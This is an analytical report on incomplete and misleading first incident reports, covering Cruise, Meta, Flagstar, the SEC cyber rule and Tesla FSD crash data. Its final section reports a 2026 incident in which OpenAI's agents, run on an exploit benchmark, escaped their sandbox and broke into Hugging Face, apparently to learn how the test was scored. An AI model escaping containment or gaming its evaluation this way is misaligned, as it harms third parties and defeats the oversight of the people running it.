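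NHTSA (2026) cited at least one of the late reports on the list of 123, report 13781-7181, when it upgraded a separate investigation into how Tesla's system detects poor visibility.

### The 2026 comments and NHTSA's reply

NHTSA asked for comments on the order in March 2026, as part of renewing its permission to collect the reports. IIHS and Consumer Reports both supported the order and wanted better data from it.

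| Request | Who made it | What NHTSA replied |
|---|---|---|
| Stop companies redacting whole narratives, or treat crash details as confidential only rarely | IIHS; Consumer Reports | The law limits what NHTSA can release, but it will keep reviewing whether it can publish more |
| Publish one up-to-date record for each crash | IIHS | It will consider ways to present the data that help the public |
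| Require companies to report miles travelled | IIHS | This would change the purpose of the order and add to the burden; NHTSA can ask for mileage in an investigation |
| Record the automation level in use immediately before impact | IIHS | The 30-second window remains; NHTSA can ask for the specific level in an investigation |
| Make manufacturers look for crashes if they can receive data from their cars | Consumer Reports | The existing definition of notice remains |

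NHTSA left the order unchanged. Its replies reflect its view of the reports as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding safety defects. An investigator can telephone the company about a missing fact, so a gap in the report causes the agency little trouble, but a researcher who has only the public file cannot fill the gap that way.

NHTSA's reply on notice is less convincing. Consumer Reports had objected that a manufacturer with the technical means to detect crashes can choose not to collect the data, and gave Ford's two fatal crashes as its main example. NHTSA replies that its definition of notice covers information from any source and in any form, not just telemetry. This does not answer the objection, because the definition does not apply when the manufacturer receives no information.

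It proposes requiring any manufacturer that can receive data or monitor its vehicles' performance to identify and report crashes. This would probably reveal many crashes that now go unreported. It would also require manufacturers to look for information as well as pass it on, a requirement NHTSA has so far avoided. If the duty applied only to cars that can transmit data, it might give manufacturers a reason to leave that capability out of cheaper models.

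These arguments may come up again, because NHTSA wrote in May 2026 that it was planning to make the order a permanent regulation and that the public could comment on the order's scope if it published a proposal. It also promised to reconsider the 30-second window during that work. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a proposal. The current order runs until April 2028, three years after it was issued.

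## Telling an unfinished report from a misleading one

When a first report turns out to be wrong, a regulator has to decide whether to have it corrected or to punish the company. Three questions help:

1. What did the company know when it filed?
2. Did it mark what it did not know?
3. How soon did it correct the report after learning the missing fact?

A reader can usually tell from the report itself whether the company said what information was missing. To judge how quickly the company corrected the report, the reader also needs to know when it learned the new fact, but companies tend to leave that date out of their SEC amendments. Finding out what a company knew requires internal messages, drafts and interviews, so the best evidence comes from cases that investigators have already examined.

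A report is unfinished if the company lacked a fact and said so. If a company presented a guess as a finding, it made an error, perhaps a careless one. If it left out an important fact it knew, the report was misleading from the start, and a quick correction only limits the harm. An honest statement can also become misleading if the company keeps repeating it after learning it is false.

### Cruise: the account that stopped too early

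On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (six metres).

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review how it had dealt with regulators afterwards. The firm interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents, according to the copy of its report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. Most of the times below come from the blogger Luu's detailed notes on that review.

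| When | Inside Cruise | What NHTSA received |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October, 3:45 a.m. | An engineer tells colleagues that the car drove on after stopping, probably with the pedestrian underneath | Nothing yet |
| 6:00–6:45 a.m. | Managers discuss the dragging in two meetings | Nothing yet |
| 10:30 a.m. | Staff who have prepared an explanation of the second movement do not give it | A video call that does not mention the dragging; the video fails at key moments |
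| 1:40 p.m. | Staff upload the full video | A recording that shows the dragging |
| 2:37 p.m. | A deputy general counsel has approved the written account | The first report, without the dragging |
| 11 October | A paralegal finds no updates to add | The ten-day report, still without the dragging |
| 3 November | The chief legal officer has asked for a complete account | An updated report that describes the dragging |

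The date of the last report comes from NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the agency's September 2024 settlement with Cruise. Luu dates that report a day earlier, but the settlement is the better authority.

Cruise does badly on all three questions. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company filed its first report. The report did not mark any gap, so a reader would have assumed the account was complete. Cruise corrected it after 31 days, by which time *Forbes* had reported the dragging, NHTSA had opened an investigation and California had suspended the company's driverless permits.

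Cruise's best defence is that NHTSA received the video 57 minutes before the report. This is good evidence that Cruise did not plan to hide the dragging from the agency altogether. But NHTSA asked on its form for a written description of "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", and the dragging was the most important event after the first impact. Anyone who later relied on the written account alone would have missed it. Quinn Emanuel called it "fundamentally flawed" to think that a video relieved Cruise of the need to tell regulators the relevant facts.

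The drafting history also makes it hard to believe that the omission was a simple oversight. According to Luu's notes, the deputy general counsel had that morning called the car's second movement the "biggest issue" and said that Cruise would need to explain it. The government affairs team then suggested changes to the draft report as small as replacing "launching" with "deflecting" in the description of how the other car threw the pedestrian, but the review found no discussion of adding that the Cruise car had dragged the pedestrian.

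The ten-day report is a different kind of failure. The paralegal who filed it had full authority to decide whether it needed new information, and asked three colleagues whether there were any updates, "in particular, any status on the ped". One answered no, meaning only that there was no news of the pedestrian's medical condition. The paralegal thought the answer covered the whole incident and repeated the original account. Luu's notes quote the review's finding that nobody had told the paralegal to add the dragging to the report.

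This was an honest mistake if judged by what the paralegal had been asked to add. NHTSA instead judged the report by what Cruise as a company knew. That seems the right standard, because otherwise a company could protect itself by assigning the report to someone who had missed the meetings. But it can be hard on a large company in the first few hours. A contractor at the scene had photographed signs of the dragging on the night of the crash, several hours before the engineer's message. It would be unreasonable to expect a press officer to know that at midnight.

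Cruise's statements to journalists show how an honest error can turn into a misleading statement. Soon after midnight, the communications team wrote in its talking points that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian, not knowing that this was inaccurate. Its senior members had learned of the error by the end of the 6:45 a.m. meeting, but the team kept giving the claim to reporters, and several outlets published it. Cruise dropped the wording on 13 October, after an employee asked the legal department about it.

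### Did Cruise intend to mislead?

In January 2024 Cruise published Quinn Emanuel's conclusion that the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The law firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, among other failings. It also found that managers were fixated on correcting news stories that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision.

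Ten months later, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had admitted to the crime of giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, Cruise had to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors could revive the charge if it broke the terms. Its settlement with NHTSA had already cost it $1.5 million.

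The admission is stronger evidence than the review. Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators and had not finished reviewing documents. Smith (2024) points out that the firm represented both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the review contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. But a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission does not establish what each employee was thinking. A reader can judge the first report without knowing that, because it is enough that Cruise knew about the dragging and left it out.

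### Meta: facts the company could have included

The Irish case depended on what the company was able to report, regardless of whether it meant to hide anything. Between 14 and 28 September 2018, intruders exploited a flaw in Facebook's "View As" feature, which lets users see how their page looks to someone else. Combined with a video uploader, the feature produced a token, a digital key that opened the other person's account. The intruders reached about 29 million accounts, about 3 million of them in Europe. Meta's Irish company notified the regulator on 28 September.

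More than six years later, in December 2024, the Irish Data Protection Commission found in *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* that the notification lacked information that Meta "could and should have included". The missing information included the nature of the breach, the categories of people and records affected, and the likely consequences.

| Failing | Fine |
|---|---|
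| Incomplete notification (Article 33(3)) | €8 million |
| Failure to document the facts of the breach (Article 33(5)) | €3 million |
| Failure to build data protection into the system's design (Article 25(1)) | €130 million |
| Tokens that gave unnecessarily broad access by default (Article 25(2)) | €110 million |
| Total | €251 million |

The incomplete notification therefore accounts for about 3% of the total, so news stories about a €251 million fine for the breach are a poor guide to the fine for an incomplete first report.

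"Could have included" is a stricter test than "knew", because it also covers facts a company could have established in the time available. This seems fair for the kinds of information missing here. Counting affected accounts may take days of work on server logs, but a company that knows intruders could open whole Facebook profiles also knows what a profile contains, including names, email addresses, religion and posts.

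"Should have included" limits the test to information the law requires. Article 33 imposes no general duty to report every early theory about an attack. The Commission's summary gives no date on which Meta supplied the rest, so we cannot judge how quickly Meta made the correction.

The smaller €3 million fine may matter more for judging other first reports. The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) explains that a controller must document the facts of a breach and how it responded, so that the authority can verify compliance. Without records from the time, nobody can reliably reconstruct what the company knew on the day it filed. If the law punished only misleading notifications, a company with poor records would be safer than one with good records. The separate duty to document the breach removes some of that advantage.

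### Flagstar: a risk that had already happened

The US bank Flagstar misled investors and customers by understating an attack it already knew about. In late 2021 an intruder broke into its network, encrypted data and stole personal information about roughly 1.5 million people. SEC (2024) summarises the case that followed, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Caps 2024 with Another Cyber Enforcement Action* adds detail from the SEC's order.

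| Date | What had already happened | What Flagstar stated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022, annual report | The attack had encrypted about 30% of the bank's workstations and servers and disrupted its network | Cyberattacks "may interrupt our business or compromise the sensitive data of our customers" |
| 17 June 2022, notice to customers | The bank had finished its forensic review early that month and knew that customer data had been stolen | There had been unauthorised "access" to its network and customer data |
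| 9 August 2022, quarterly report | The attack was at least seven months old | The bank had "recently" had a cyber incident |

None of these was filed under Item 1.05, which did not exist yet. In March the bank may still have been unsure of the extent of the theft, but it almost certainly knew about the disruption. By June the forensic work was complete, so the bank could no longer use an unfinished investigation as an excuse.

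The SEC found Flagstar negligent, which is less serious than deliberate deception. The bank agreed to pay $3.55 million without admitting or denying the findings. According to Morrison Foerster, the people who decided on the bank's disclosures had received regular updates about the attack but lacked guidance on which factors to consider in deciding whether it was material.

Debevoise's account of the Flagstar case differs considerably from the SEC's own summary. According to Debevoise, Flagstar learned on 24 January 2021 that attackers had stolen customer data, reported "no evidence" of unauthorised access the next day, and corrected this on 9 February. That would be a clear example of a misleading first report, but the SEC's summary mentions neither filing. Debevoise also list a violation of the rule on Form 8-K filings, while the SEC lists violations of the rules on annual and quarterly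 reports.

Debevoise may have confused two breaches. Skadden's *Flagstar* (2021), a letter from the bank's lawyers to Washington State's attorney general, describes an incident at Accellion, a supplier of file-sharing software. Accellion warned Flagstar of a vulnerability on 22 January 2021, and the bank learned two days later that it was affected. The January 2021 story is not a reliable account of the basis for the SEC's penalty.

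### What "no evidence" means

Companies often write that they have "no evidence" of stolen data. This can be true because the company searched the right records and found nothing, or because it has not searched at all. Most readers will assume that it has searched.

Suppose a company finds an intruder on a file server on Monday and has to report by Thursday. The server's logs cover only the last ten days, and the investigators have read four days' worth. The company could describe the situation in several ways.

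| Wording | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|
| "We have no evidence that data was taken." | Very little, without knowing whether anyone looked |
| "We have not yet finished examining whether data was taken." | The question is open and an answer may follow |
| "We have read four of the ten days of logs and found no sign of copying. We have no logs from before then." | How far the search has gone, and that part of the answer may never come |
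| "An attack could expose customer data." | Nothing about this incident; the sentence is misleading if the company knows that data has been exposed |

The most detailed version is also the safest for the company. If the investigators find signs of copying on Friday, the first report will still accurately describe what they knew on Thursday. "No evidence" would also have been literally true, but customers who didn't change their passwords because of it would have good reason to complain.

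The company must not use any of these phrases to hide a fact it knows. If an investigator has already found a copied customer file, "not yet finished examining" would be true of the investigation as a whole but still misleading. The company should report the file and then explain what it still has to check.

A vague verb can have a similar effect. Flagstar reported "access" when it knew that the intruder had taken data. The word was accurate, but it left open the less serious possibility that the intruder had only looked around. Cruise's written account instead ended before the dragging began, which is harder to spot because the reader has no reason to ask what came next.

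V.F. Corporation's first filing, which disclosed what the company knew and named what was still missing, is a better model than any of these.

### The dispute over second-guessing

Punishing companies over their incident reports may lead them to write less. Two members of the SEC raised a similar concern on 22 October 2024, when the agency announced settlements with four technology companies. All four had suffered intrusions connected with the attack on SolarWinds, whose Orion software many companies used.

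The penalties were $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast. *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Dissent, 2024), a blogger's repost of the SEC press release, gives the first three figures. The Mimecast figure is the bottom of the range in *SEC Announces Settlements with Four Issuers regarding Cybersecurity Disclosures* (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

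Commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against the settlements and accused the majority of playing "Monday morning quarterback", or criticising decisions in hindsight. They argued that the SEC was making policy through individual penalties, and that the details the companies had left out were immaterial. Under securities law, an omitted fact is material only if it would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available to investors.

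Avaya was one of their examples. *More on "SEC Targets Cyber Disclosures"* (2024) reports that the majority treated the likely involvement of a foreign state as a material fact that Avaya should have disclosed. The dissenters disagreed, citing the SEC's own work on its 2023 disclosure rule. They have a good point, because early attributions can be wrong, as UnitedHealth's apparently was. A company that expects a penalty for leaving out a suspected attacker has a reason to name one too soon.

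The majority answered that being the victim of an attack does not entitle a company to mislead its investors. Password Protected's *SEC Settles Charges for Alleged Misleading Disclosures* (2024) quotes the SEC as saying that each company had "negligently minimized" its incident, and that this served to "further victimize" shareholders. According to Carlton Fields' *SEC Commissioners on the Hunt for Materiality*, the SEC found in its orders that each company knew an intruder had accessed its systems.

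The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about how important the details were. If the companies knew what the SEC says they knew, the majority was not blaming them for failing to predict how an investigation would end. It used hindsight only if it judged a detail's importance by what became clear later. Since all four companies settled, no court decided which details were material.

The courts have not fully supported the SEC's approach either. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds itself. According to Morrison Foerster, the dismissed claims included some about how the company had described its risks, yet the SEC used a similar theory against Flagstar five months later.

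### How penalties change what companies write

Suppose a company thinks a breach affected about 40,000 people but sees a 25% chance that this figure is badly wrong. If the regulator fines companies $400,000 for a wrong figure and never for a blank, reporting the estimate has an expected cost of $100,000. Leaving the field blank costs nothing, so a sensible lawyer will recommend doing that.

Now suppose the regulator accepts figures marked as estimates and fines companies $400,000 for withholding a figure they had. If the regulator has a 25% chance of discovering the withheld figure, leaving the field blank has an expected cost of $100,000, and giving the estimate costs nothing. The advice is now to give the estimate, even though the fine is the same size.

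The second policy works only if the regulator has some chance of finding out what the company knew. If that chance falls to 1%, the expected cost of withholding the figure drops to $4,000, and some companies may take the risk. This is a reason to require records from the time of the incident, as the GDPR does.

A regulator that accepts "under investigation" indefinitely gives companies little reason to complete their reports. Vague language can also easily carry over from earlier filings. According to Morrison Foerster, the SEC alleged that Flagstar's warning about possible attacks mirrored the wording of the bank's annual report for 2020, which was written before the attack took place.

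Little direct evidence shows how strongly penalties affect first reports. The four companies' settlements and Flagstar's came late in 2024 and concerned statements made before Item 1.05 existed. Companies had already moved many disclosures to the shorter Item 8.01 filings after the staff's advice in May, so a change in their wording after October would be hard to attribute to the fines.

The Cruise case shows that a company can report too little for reasons other than fear of being wrong. In October 2023 one of its lawyers drafted an explanation of why the first report had omitted the dragging. The lawyer wrote that such reports were meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred, and called the short account Cruise's "usual practice". Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the form's request for details of what happened after the crash. The same lawyer later objected to including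 the dragging in the November report, while General Motors pressed for a fuller account.

### What protects an honest mistake

All three regimes make allowances for facts a company could not have known, but none gives it complete immunity for errors made in good faith.

NHTSA's order is the main protection for companies that file unfinished reports, because an honest "unknown" complies with it even if the answer later proves to be serious. The penalty provisions cited in the Cruise settlement contain no separate exception for good faith, and each day of a violation counts as a separate violation. Criminal liability is narrower, since the charge against Cruise depended on an intent to influence the investigation, and a company that makes an honest mistake has no such intent.

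NHTSA has also been lenient toward a company that corrected its own reports. As part of the settlement, Cruise reviewed all its earlier crash reports and added details to four of them, mostly about what the automated system had done. These were low-speed crashes without a severe injury. NHTSA agreed to release Cruise from civil penalties over all the crash reports it had filed up to that point, once Cruise had paid the $1.5 million and the settlement's term had ended.

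Securities law is stricter about carelessness, because the SEC can bring a case like Flagstar's for negligence. A company that sincerely believed its statement may still be liable if it failed to take reasonable care. Instruction 2 to Item 1.05 protects a company that says it has not yet determined a required fact, provided it supplies the fact on time. The SEC's Rule 13a-11 also gives a company some protection from fraud claims if it fails to file under Item 1.05, but not if it files and makes a false statement.

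The GDPR gives controllers the most leeway for early errors, because they can notify in phases and withdraw a false alarm. When an authority decides on a fine for a violation, Article 83 requires it to consider whether the controller acted intentionally or negligently. The Irish decision limits phased notification to facts that the controller could not have included in the first notification.

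## What a regulator or the public can do with an incomplete report

Whether an incomplete report is good enough depends on what its reader wants to do with it. A regulator may want to open an inquiry, and another company may want to know whether it faces the same danger. Investors and victims use reports to make decisions, and researchers want to count incidents and compare companies.

| Use | What the reader needs at once | What can wait |
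|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | The product or organisation involved, and the circumstances in outline | The cause, the full harm, how often it happens |
| Warning others | The weakness, and who else might have it | The number of people affected, the cost |
| Informing investors or victims | For investors, what has stopped working; for victims, the kind of data taken | Exact counts, technical details |
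| Compiling statistics | A report on every incident, the same fields filled in, and a measure of exposure such as miles driven | Almost nothing |

### Opening an inquiry

Four crash reports were enough for NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October 2024 into Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" (FSD) in an estimated 2.4 million cars. FSD is a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), in each case a Tesla crashed with FSD engaged after entering an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury. The death happened in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to the database entry described in ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*.

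NHTSA still had a lot to find out. In a letter of 5 November, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), it asked Tesla for the software version, the speed at impact, any video and logs, the number of visibility alerts before each crash, and the time between the last alert and the impact. The request also covered crashes that Tesla had not reported, so NHTSA may already have had some of these facts from the four reports. The alerts were central because NHTSA wanted to know whether drivers had enough information to react when the system reached its limits.

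The agency could tolerate these gaps because it has the legal power to make a manufacturer answer, but it needed to know the circumstances of the crashes. NHTSA could see a pattern in the four crashes only because it knew that FSD was engaged in all of them and that glare, fog or dust had reduced visibility in each. It would still have seen the pattern if the injury field had been unknown, though the pattern might have seemed less urgent.

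By 18 March 2026 the list had grown to nine crashes, and NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. It had also narrowed the suspected defect. In 2024 it was asking whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) focuses on whether the system detects that its cameras can no longer see well and warns the driver in time. NHTSA knew where to look from the first reports, but it needed 17 months of questions and answers to reach this stage, and it has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

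The same document gives some idea of the harm a late report can do. Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, 212 days after it happened. Whether that broke the order depends on when Tesla had notice of the crash. The day after filing, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The dates are a good argument for filing even a sparse report early, though they do not prove that filing prompted the update.

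### Warning others

A company that wants to protect itself from the kind of attack that hit another company needs to know how the intruder got in, and has little use for the number of victims.

Item 1.05 filings are poor warnings for this reason. According to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk*, the item requires companies to describe mainly an incident's impact, with less emphasis on its underlying details. If a retailer discloses that an attack has stopped its online orders, a competitor learns that an attack took place but not which software to fix.

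Confidential reports can serve this purpose better. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can pass on "indicators of compromise", technical traces such as an internet address the attacker used, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Even one trace is useful when the victim doesn't yet know what the attacker took.

Public reports may help defenders more slowly. DFRLab's *Who's Afraid of the SEC?* (2023) argues that standardised public data about incidents would benefit the wider cybersecurity community as well as investors. A company can also publish an early warning that goes beyond what securities law requires, as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did in 2026.

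### Informing investors and victims

The SEC (2023) said its cyber rule was meant to "enhance and standardize" companies' disclosures. In a University of Washington doctoral thesis, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets*, Bell (2026) compared Form 8-K filings with other ways of announcing a breach to examine whether the rule had made disclosure faster and more informative.

Bell found that companies disclosed incidents sooner after discovery in 8-Ks than through other channels. After the rule, companies were more likely to file an 8-K, so breaches became public far more quickly. The first filings also became shorter and less specific, but more likely to discuss materiality and to have a follow-up. The public abstract gives no sample size or effect sizes, and the university has restricted access to the full thesis until July 2028.

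Other figures suggest that disclosure became much faster. SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures* puts the average delay for breaches in 2021 at 79 days but doesn't explain the calculation. Debevoise's average for Item 1.05 filings in the first year was 7.88 business days. The samples are too different for the gap to measure the effect of the rule, though it is in the same direction as Bell's result.

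Bell also found that share prices reacted more strongly to 8-Ks than to other breach disclosures, after controlling for incident severity. That could mean 8-Ks contain better information, or only that investors find them easier to use. The difference was present throughout the sample, so it is not evidence that the new rule improved the filings.

*Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 Item 1.05 filings by 36 companies. Share prices fell 3.07% on average from the day before the filing to five trading days after it. Companies worth less than $2 billion lost 7.49% (24 filings), while larger ones gained 0.43% (29 filings).

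These figures have two problems. Block did not compare the shares with the rest of the market, so a general fall in prices would look like a reaction to the filing. Block also treated repeated filings by one company as separate incidents. For example, the three filings from the electronics manufacturer Key Tronic all have the date 6 May 2024 in their file names, so they are almost certainly one first report and two amendments.

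Ostertág and Stanek, in *Impact of cybersecurity incidents on stock prices*, dealt with the first problem by comparing each share with a fund for its sector. Across 48 filings, prices fell by an average of 3.09% over five days, and by 3.12% relative to the sector. They too counted amendments separately, but they disclose this and warn that a few companies with other troubles could skew the results. Four filings by industrial companies, whose shares fell by 21% on average, account for more than half of the total fall. Without them, the average fall over five days would be about 1.4%. Both studies use many of the same filings, so their similar averages confirm each other less than they seem to.

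Investors seem to learn something from an incomplete report of an attack. They reacted much less to another part of the same rule, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen studied those descriptions at 3,440 companies and found little market reaction, according to Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent*.

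It is less clear that investors can tell a serious incident from a mild one. Ostertág and Stanek used a small language model to rate each incident's severity from the text of its filing. It rated 35 of the 48 incidents "moderate" and three "high", and shares in the companies with "high" ratings rose by an average of 2.35% over five days. Three filings are too few to draw conclusions from, and the model may have been bad at the task. But even a better reader would struggle to judge severity from a filing that left the financial impact undetermined.

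Customers whose data an intruder has stolen most need to know what kind of data it was, because that determines whether they should change a password or watch their bank account. Yet most of the companies in Debevoise's count left this out of their first report. The total number of people affected helps customers much less, since nobody could tell from V.F.'s figure of 35.5 million whether they were included.

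### Why crash rates and rankings fail

After NHTSA opened its FSD case, the Tesla fan site Tesla Oracle published *Tesla FSD investigated by NHTSA for 4 incidents* (2024), whose headline compared the four reported incidents with "2.4 million vehicles and billions of miles driven". Dividing the vehicles by the incidents gives one crash per 600,000 cars, which looks like a very low crash rate.

NHTSA chose the four crashes because they all happened in poor visibility, so they were not a count of all crashes with FSD engaged. The list later grew to nine, partly because Tesla's answers revealed more crashes. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting.

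A useful rate would divide crashes in poor visibility by miles driven with FSD in poor visibility. The number of cars with FSD is a poor substitute for that mileage, because a car may drive for months without anyone switching the system on, and so is total FSD mileage, most of which is presumably in clear weather. NHTSA had to ask Tesla even for basic mileage, broken down by month and by whether the system was in use.

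Rankings of companies go wrong in a similar way. Suppose two manufacturers' systems each drive ten million miles, and the first company's cars crash 20 times and the second's 30 times. The first company receives data from its cars and reports 18 crashes, while the second relies on phone calls from owners and reports nine. The reported rates are 1.8 crashes per million miles for the first company and 0.9 for the second, so the second looks twice as safe, although its cars crashed 50% more often. Even complete and accurate answers in all 27 reports would not correct the ranking, because the other 23 crashes would still be missing.

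A count of first reports can support a claim about a minimum, such as "at least nine crashes", but not a claim that something is rare.

### The case against early filing

Five US financial trade associations, including the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), make the most developed case against early public reports. They first asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025, in SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking on the Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), and asked again in April 2026, in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026). The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, may be receptive. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) reports that he has signalled scepticism about whether the item is useful or necessary.

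The associations argue that disclosure takes up responders' time, because a company has to bring in outside lawyers, and often consult its insurers, while its staff are still fighting the attack. This is plausible, and NHTSA accepted a similar argument about staffing when it extended its reporting deadline from one day to five. But the SEC's four days start when a company decides that an incident is material, so companies have more time than the petition's word "rapid" suggests. The associations' 2026 letter describes the burden but doesn't measure it.

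Making reports confidential might not remove the burden either. In February 2025, four of the five associations objected to CISA's proposed rule on confidential incident reports, again arguing that it would draw resources away from defence (SIFMA, *Financial Trades Urge CISA to Rescind and Revise Overly Broad Cyber Reporting*, 2025). They support the law behind the rule but think CISA's version requires too much.

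The associations call public disclosure of an ongoing incident "a gift for other threat actors", who might exploit the same weakness or strike while the company is busy. Peirce (2023), an SEC commissioner, raised the same concern in *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, her dissent from the rule. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, supported other parts of the proposal but objected to publicly disclosing attacks that companies had not yet contained.

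Item 1.05's focus on impact limits how much a public filing helps an attacker. An attacker who reads that online orders have stopped learns little about the weakness. But they do learn that the victim has noticed the attack, and may then destroy evidence or move faster.

The attorney general can delay a filing in serious cases, but the associations consider this exception too narrow and complicated. To use it, a company must contact the FBI or another agency promptly after deciding that the incident is material, and supply details it may barely have. They add that a government shutdown could slow the answer. These are good reasons to make the exception easier to use, but weaker reasons to rescind the whole item. The associations do not name a company in their letter that suffered a further attack because of its filing.

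In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV, which later attacked Change Healthcare, complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had failed to disclose the breach. The petition cites this as an example of criminals using the disclosure rule to extort companies that have not paid.

AlphV complained about a month before companies had to comply with Item 1.05, so MeridianLink could not yet have violated it. The episode still supports the associations' point, because a threat to call the regulator can frighten a company whether or not it has broken a rule. Rescinding the item would remove one such threat, but criminals could still threaten to report a victim under other breach laws or to publish the data. A company that has already filed has much less to fear from this tactic, which is a reason to file promptly.

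According to the associations, companies have to "lock in" public statements before the facts are clear. Shareholders' lawyers may use any mistakes in them in court, and insurers may use an early filing to refuse a claim. The associations also fear that staff will write less freely to one another during investigations. UnitedHealth's apparent mistake about its attacker shows that an early filing can mislead, but a company can avoid such mistakes by leaving open what it does not yet know.

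The associations have a stronger point about liability. Because companies formally file these reports with the SEC, they can face strict liability for errors in some circumstances, meaning they can be liable even if they were not careless. The protection the associations want for forward-looking statements would reduce the legal risk of making an honest forecast about an incident's scope or impact, without allowing a company to misstate what it already knows.

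The associations also complain that companies "inundated" investors with immaterial incidents to avoid being second-guessed. That was a fair description of early 2024. Since the SEC staff's advice that May, by the associations' figures, companies have made about 50 cyber disclosures under Item 8.01, which is voluntary, and Item 1.05 filings more than halved in 2025. The associations conclude that Item 1.05 is unnecessary, but the same figures could equally mean that the advice worked and companies now report immaterial incidents under Item 8.01, where investors can recognise them.

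Financial companies already face at least ten federal requirements to report cyber incidents confidentially. The associations argue that these reports give agencies and banks time to organise a defence before the attacker is alerted, and that a public filing shortens that time. They are probably right that a few days of secrecy can be more useful for warning others than a press headline.

A confidential report does not inform investors or customers, though. For this reason, DFRLab, writing about the SEC's proposal before the final rule, regards public disclosure as a complement to confidential reporting. The associations reply that companies would still have to disclose material incidents under older rules, and could use Item 8.01 to do so. But a company that uses Item 8.01 does not later have to supply the facts it left out.

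## A 2026 AI incident followed from first statement to full report

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long series of steps by itself. Hugging Face said it did not know which model had powered the attack. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been running them on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software, in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet.

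Fuller accounts followed the first statements until late August, so readers can compare the two. All of these accounts were voluntary public statements, and California's SB 53 apparently did not require a report. A single incident is also weak evidence of how often first reports are wrong, and six facts are too few for a useful fill rate or correction rate.

### The accounts side by side

Hugging Face published its notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) took responsibility in a post on 21 July, which it updated on 28 and 29 July. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, and the blogger Willison (2026) used it to draw up a chronology in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

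On 26 August OpenAI released a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The independent evaluator METR published its findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

| Field | 16 July | 21 July | 27 July–5 August | 26 August | Type of change |
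|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model" | The "pre-release model" was a research prototype never meant for release | Mainly the research prototype | Gap filled; "pre-release" corrected |
| How many agents | No number | No number | "An autonomous AI agent" (Hugging Face) | About 1,200 in contact, about 700 in the attack (METR) | Gap filled |
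| When it began | "Over a weekend" | No start date | 9 July for the first recovered action; May for earlier related activity | 8 July for the escape; 11 July for the break-in | Gap filled |
| Third parties besides Hugging Face | None named | None named | Four accounts on four services | A Modal customer's application; an account at "Organization 1" | Gap partly filled |
| Motive | Not stated | To obtain test solutions | Not addressed in OpenAI's updates | Mainly to learn how the test was scored (METR) | Statement corrected |
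| Who detected it | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, and OpenAI "internally" | OpenAI's investigation dated to 19 July | OpenAI had also missed signs since May | Gap filled |

### What Hugging Face could report on 16 July

Hugging Face had logs of more than 17,000 events to draw on for its notice. It reported access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials (the passwords and keys that its services use). It also disclosed that it had not finished assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data, and that it did not know which model had powered the agents.

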